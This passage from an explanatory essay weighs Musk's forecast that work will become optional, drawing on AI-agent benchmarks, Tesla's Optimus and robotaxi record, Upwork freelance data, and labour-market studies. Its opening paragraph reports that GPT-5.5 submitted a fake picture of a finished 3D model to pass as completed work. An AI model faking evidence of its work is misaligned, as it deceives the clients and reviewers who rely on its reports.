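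Someone would still have to find the one project in six that was acceptable. When the Center had AI do this, the automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model. This supports the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the difficulty of checking work may hold automation back more than the difficulty of doing it, at least for now.

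### Why the tests disagree

Agents do far better on GDPval, an OpenAI test that is closer to ordinary office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet, based on their own jobs. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals on about 71% of the GDPval tasks. The same model passed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

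The kind of output a project requires probably matters more than its length. A freelance project can require a set of architectural drawings or an animated film with sound, and the projects use 72 file types in all. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle much better. The freelance projects are also somewhat longer, taking a person a median of 11.5 hours, but among them, the ones that take people more time are not reliably harder for AI, according to 新智元.

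So Musk's "half or more" looks far too high on one test and too low on the other, but neither test measures whole jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third called APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to mean that AI is more useful, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could take over an entire profession.

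The bookkeeper in the couple, for example, spends part of the week finding out why a supplier's invoice is missing and whom to ask about it. No test of AI agents includes that problem. But a firm can cut staff before software can do the whole job. If agents took over 60% of the work of ten bookkeepers, the firm could keep four to do the rest.

### Optimus on the production line

Robots are much further behind. On a Tesla earnings call, apparently the one in July 2026, Musk said that no humanoid robot could yet do "generalized tasks", according to a transcript in AllMind's *Company*. He said the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. He expected Optimus to be the first robot that could do better.

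Tesla increased production of Optimus from a few dozen robots a week in the spring to several hundred a week in August, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, based on The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

Tesla has published no total. Its third-quarter report gave no figures for the robot's output, orders or sales (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). If Tesla kept making 300 to 500 robots a week after the start of August, it had built very roughly 5,000 to 9,000 by early December.

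Few of these robots do useful work. Tesla uses most of them for testing and collecting training data. Some work in its factories, but in supervised areas and on specific tasks that engineers have programmed. This fits Marinescu's objection that physical machines are highly specialised. Optimus is shaped like a general-purpose worker but is not one yet. Tesla is also not yet producing the version it intends to sell, which will have to meet stricter durability standards.

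On the October call, Musk named three problems Tesla has to solve before it can deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027: the AI, the mechanical design and reliability. Lambert reports that the hand is the hardest part. Its fingers have to be soft enough to hold delicate things but still survive constant wear, and unlike human skin, they cannot heal.

Training the AI is also difficult. Tesla's cars collect driving data while their owners use them, but nobody owns an Optimus. Tesla therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls the Optimus Academy. At 400 a week, building them would take between six months and a year.

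Lambert doubts Musk's claim that no competitor is close. He thinks the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai owns, are at least as far along, but says every maker of humanoid robots is struggling with the same three problems. If Lambert is right, Musk's prediction does not depend on Tesla, but no other company can make it come true soon either.

### How many robots it would take

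At its Fremont factory, Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said in October that reaching that rate would take at least another year.

Even at full speed, this factory would not make work optional. If each robot lasts five years, as in the earlier example, the number in use levels off at

1 million a year × 5 years = 5 million

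If each robot again does the work of two and a half people, five million robots would replace 12.5 million workers, about 8% of the American total. To replace many more, Tesla would need the factory it is building in Texas, which it hopes will eventually make 10 million robots a year. That output would support a fleet of 50 million, enough to do the work of 125 million people, a number equal to over three quarters of American workers.

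For 50 million robots to be at work by late 2035, when Musk's window opens, the Texas factory would have to reach full output by about late 2030. For them to be at work by the end of the window, it would have to reach full output by 2040. Neither date is impossible, especially with other companies building robots too, though this estimate covers only the United States. Software would also do some of the work instead of robots.

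Durability has a large effect on these figures. Musk said Tesla has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. If each robot lasted only a month, a factory making a million a year would keep about 83,000 in service, and nearly all of its output would replace broken ones.

### How Musk's earlier forecasts turned out

Musk has made dated forecasts about Tesla's machines for years, so we can check some of them. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road in 2020. In 2025 his goal was to offer the service to half of the US population by the end of the year. That October he reduced the goal to 8 to 10 cities, Longport reported.

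Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) lists Nevada, Florida and Arizona among the places Musk had in mind for Robotaxis. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) shows that the service did not reach Florida until July 2026 and that Tesla was still preparing in Las Vegas and Phoenix. Tesla counted seven metropolitan areas, but in one of them, the San Francisco Bay Area, a person still sat in the driver's seat.

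In *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026), techyes doubts that Musk met a forecast of 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025. He almost certainly missed it, since Tesla was making only a few dozen a week in spring 2026.

| Musk's forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | None in 2020 |
| Robotaxis for half of the US population by the end of 2025 | Before October 2025 | Cut to 8 to 10 cities |
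| Robotaxis in 8 to 10 cities by the end of 2025 | October 2025 | Seven by July 2026, one with safety drivers |
| Production of the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, in the second quarter of 2026 | October 2025 | Began on time |
| 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 | Before 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| A line for a million Optimus robots a year by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | Mostly installed by October 2026, but at least a year from that output |

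The forecast of a million Optimus robots in 2026, which people sometimes add to this list, should not count against Musk. The figure comes from a conversation at the investor Ron Baron's conference in November 2025, and The Singju Post's transcript shows that the interviewer said it while asking whether the pavements would have room for so many robots.

Musk has predicted what Tesla will build more accurately than when its machines will be able to work unsupervised. The Cybercab went into production when he said it would, and the Optimus line is nearly in place. Software that can drive anywhere and robot hands that can do any task have taken, or will take, longer than he said. His prediction about work depends mainly on these abilities.

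But the things Musk forecasts do tend to happen. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of September 2026, about eight times the total three months earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). That is still only about as far as 150 average American motorists drive in a year. Musk was wrong about Tesla more than about the technology, because Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, within the year he had named.

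Musk's record is a good reason to expect work to become optional later than he forecasts, but a poor guide to how much later, because the estimate depends entirely on how one corrects for past delays. Tesla is at least six years late with its million robotaxis, and adding six years to his window for optional work would move it to 2041 to 2051. But he had allowed about a year for the robotaxis, which have now taken more than seven. Multiplying his 10 to 20 years by seven would move the window to between 2095 and 2165.

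Musk has made one promise that can be checked much sooner. On the October call, he said that within a month or two he would show a video of Optimus doing things nobody had programmed in advance, so the video is due by about 21 December.

### Freelancers

Musk told reporters that unemployment had not risen. But if AI is replacing people, we would expect national unemployment to be among the last measures to show it. Freelance work would probably fall sooner, because a client can just stop posting jobs, while an employer has to dismiss staff or wait for them to leave.

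Clients seem to be doing this on Upwork, the marketplace where the Remote Labor Index got its projects. Upwork acknowledged early in 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to 虎嗅's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The same article cites the data firm Vollna, which examined more than 2.2 million Upwork jobs from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation.

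Beginners have lost the most. Entry-level jobs made up nearly 15% of Upwork's postings in 2024 and less than 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they fell by another 29.3%, while the whole market shrank by 19.1%. The overall fall may not be due to AI alone, since clients may also have been short of money or moved to another website. The steeper fall in entry-level jobs is stronger evidence of AI's effect, because AI does small, simple jobs best.

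Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller figure in a more careful study, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

Siddiq and Zhang also found that after ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's education, work history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in these categories, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made average work easy to get. A translator with ten years of excellent reviews still does better work than a beginner with a chatbot, but fewer clients think the difference is worth paying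 for.

AI also creates work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies have an interest in this result, but it is plausible. 虎嗅 reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Both findings can be true, because an AI project can pay more than an ordinary one and still pay less than a similar project did a year ago.

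Experienced workers have benefited most from AI. 虎嗅 describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%. If the total number of clients is not growing, the extra clients presumably came from someone else.

### Employees, and young ones in particular

The evidence on employees is more mixed. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no "discernible disruption" in the American labour market since ChatGPT's release almost three years earlier. Its researchers measured how fast the mix of occupations had changed since then, and compared this with the changes that followed the arrival of office computers and the internet. If 60 of every 100 workers are in shops and 40 in offices, and later 55 are in shops and 45 in offices, the mix has changed by 5%. The mix was changing only about one percentage point faster than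 in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun to speed up before ChatGPT existed.

This is good evidence that there had been no upheaval by the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence about the end of 2026, because agents that can carry out long tasks on their own became much better in between. The measure would also miss job losses spread evenly across occupations, since the mix would stay the same if every occupation lost a tenth of its workers.

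Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found a smaller effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment across age groups within them, using monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. A revised version that November put the figure at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

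Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out another explanation for the decline, that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. They compared workers within the same firm in the same month, since a rise in interest rates should affect a firm's receptionists as well as its programmers. The decline remained, as it did when they left out technology firms. They found it mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and much less where people use it to help or to learn.

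Their method can't rule out every other explanation. Firms short of money might cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline also began suspiciously soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had yet reorganised anything around it.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no such effect in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out an average effect larger than 1% on either. However, their data end in 2024, and because they mostly compared people who already had jobs, they were less likely to detect graduates who couldn't find work.

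The studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose four million Americans aged 22 to 25 worked in highly exposed occupations and 13% of those jobs disappeared. That would be 520,000 jobs, a severe loss for young graduates but only about 0.3% of American employment. Many of the graduates would take other work, perhaps for less pay, and so would not be counted as unemployed. Musk could therefore be right that unemployment has not risen, even if AI has already eliminated the usual entry-level jobs in some professions.

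The pattern among young employees resembles the one on Upwork, where beginners lost most and experienced people sometimes gained.

### What other forecasters expect

Kanchwala contrasts Musk's age of abundance with an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that AI will make the economy only about 1% larger by 2035. In March, Musk forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in about the same time.

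Acemoglu's reasoning, which he published in 2024, is simple enough to check. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the economy, and another that automating them would be worth the cost in about 23% of those cases. The second estimate came from the research at his own university that CNN had set against Musk's remarks in Paris. Together they leave 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed that AI would cut the total cost of these by about 14%, so productivity over ten years would rise by

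0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.6%

and extra investment would bring the effect on output to around 1%.

The formula is sound, but the numbers describe the AI of 2023 and hardly include physical work. Agents' success on the freelance projects has since risen more than sixfold in eight months. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks and halve their cost, the formula would give 25%. That would be an enormous change by ordinary standards but still far below Musk's tenfold growth, which would require machines to make far more things, not just the same things more cheaply.

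The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved closer to Musk's view. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade or more away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the leading experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had improved so quickly at mathematics. Musk goes further, predicting that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined.

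Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a proof and an AI can practise without anyone marking its work. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an experiment gives a measurable result. A bookkeeper's phone call to an angry supplier gives no such result, and engineers have to wait for a robot hand to wear out to learn how long it lasts. So expert-level AI in 2030 would not put Musk ahead of schedule unless it also solved the problems with robots, which it might well help to do.

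The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave AI about a 20% chance of rapidly improving itself past every human expert before 2029. He thought full automation was as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

Erdil's estimate falls in the middle of Musk's window, even though Erdil was arguing for the longer wait. Musk's timing for the machines is therefore not eccentric among people who study AI closely, though Erdil's estimate leaves a substantial chance that full automation will come after 2045.
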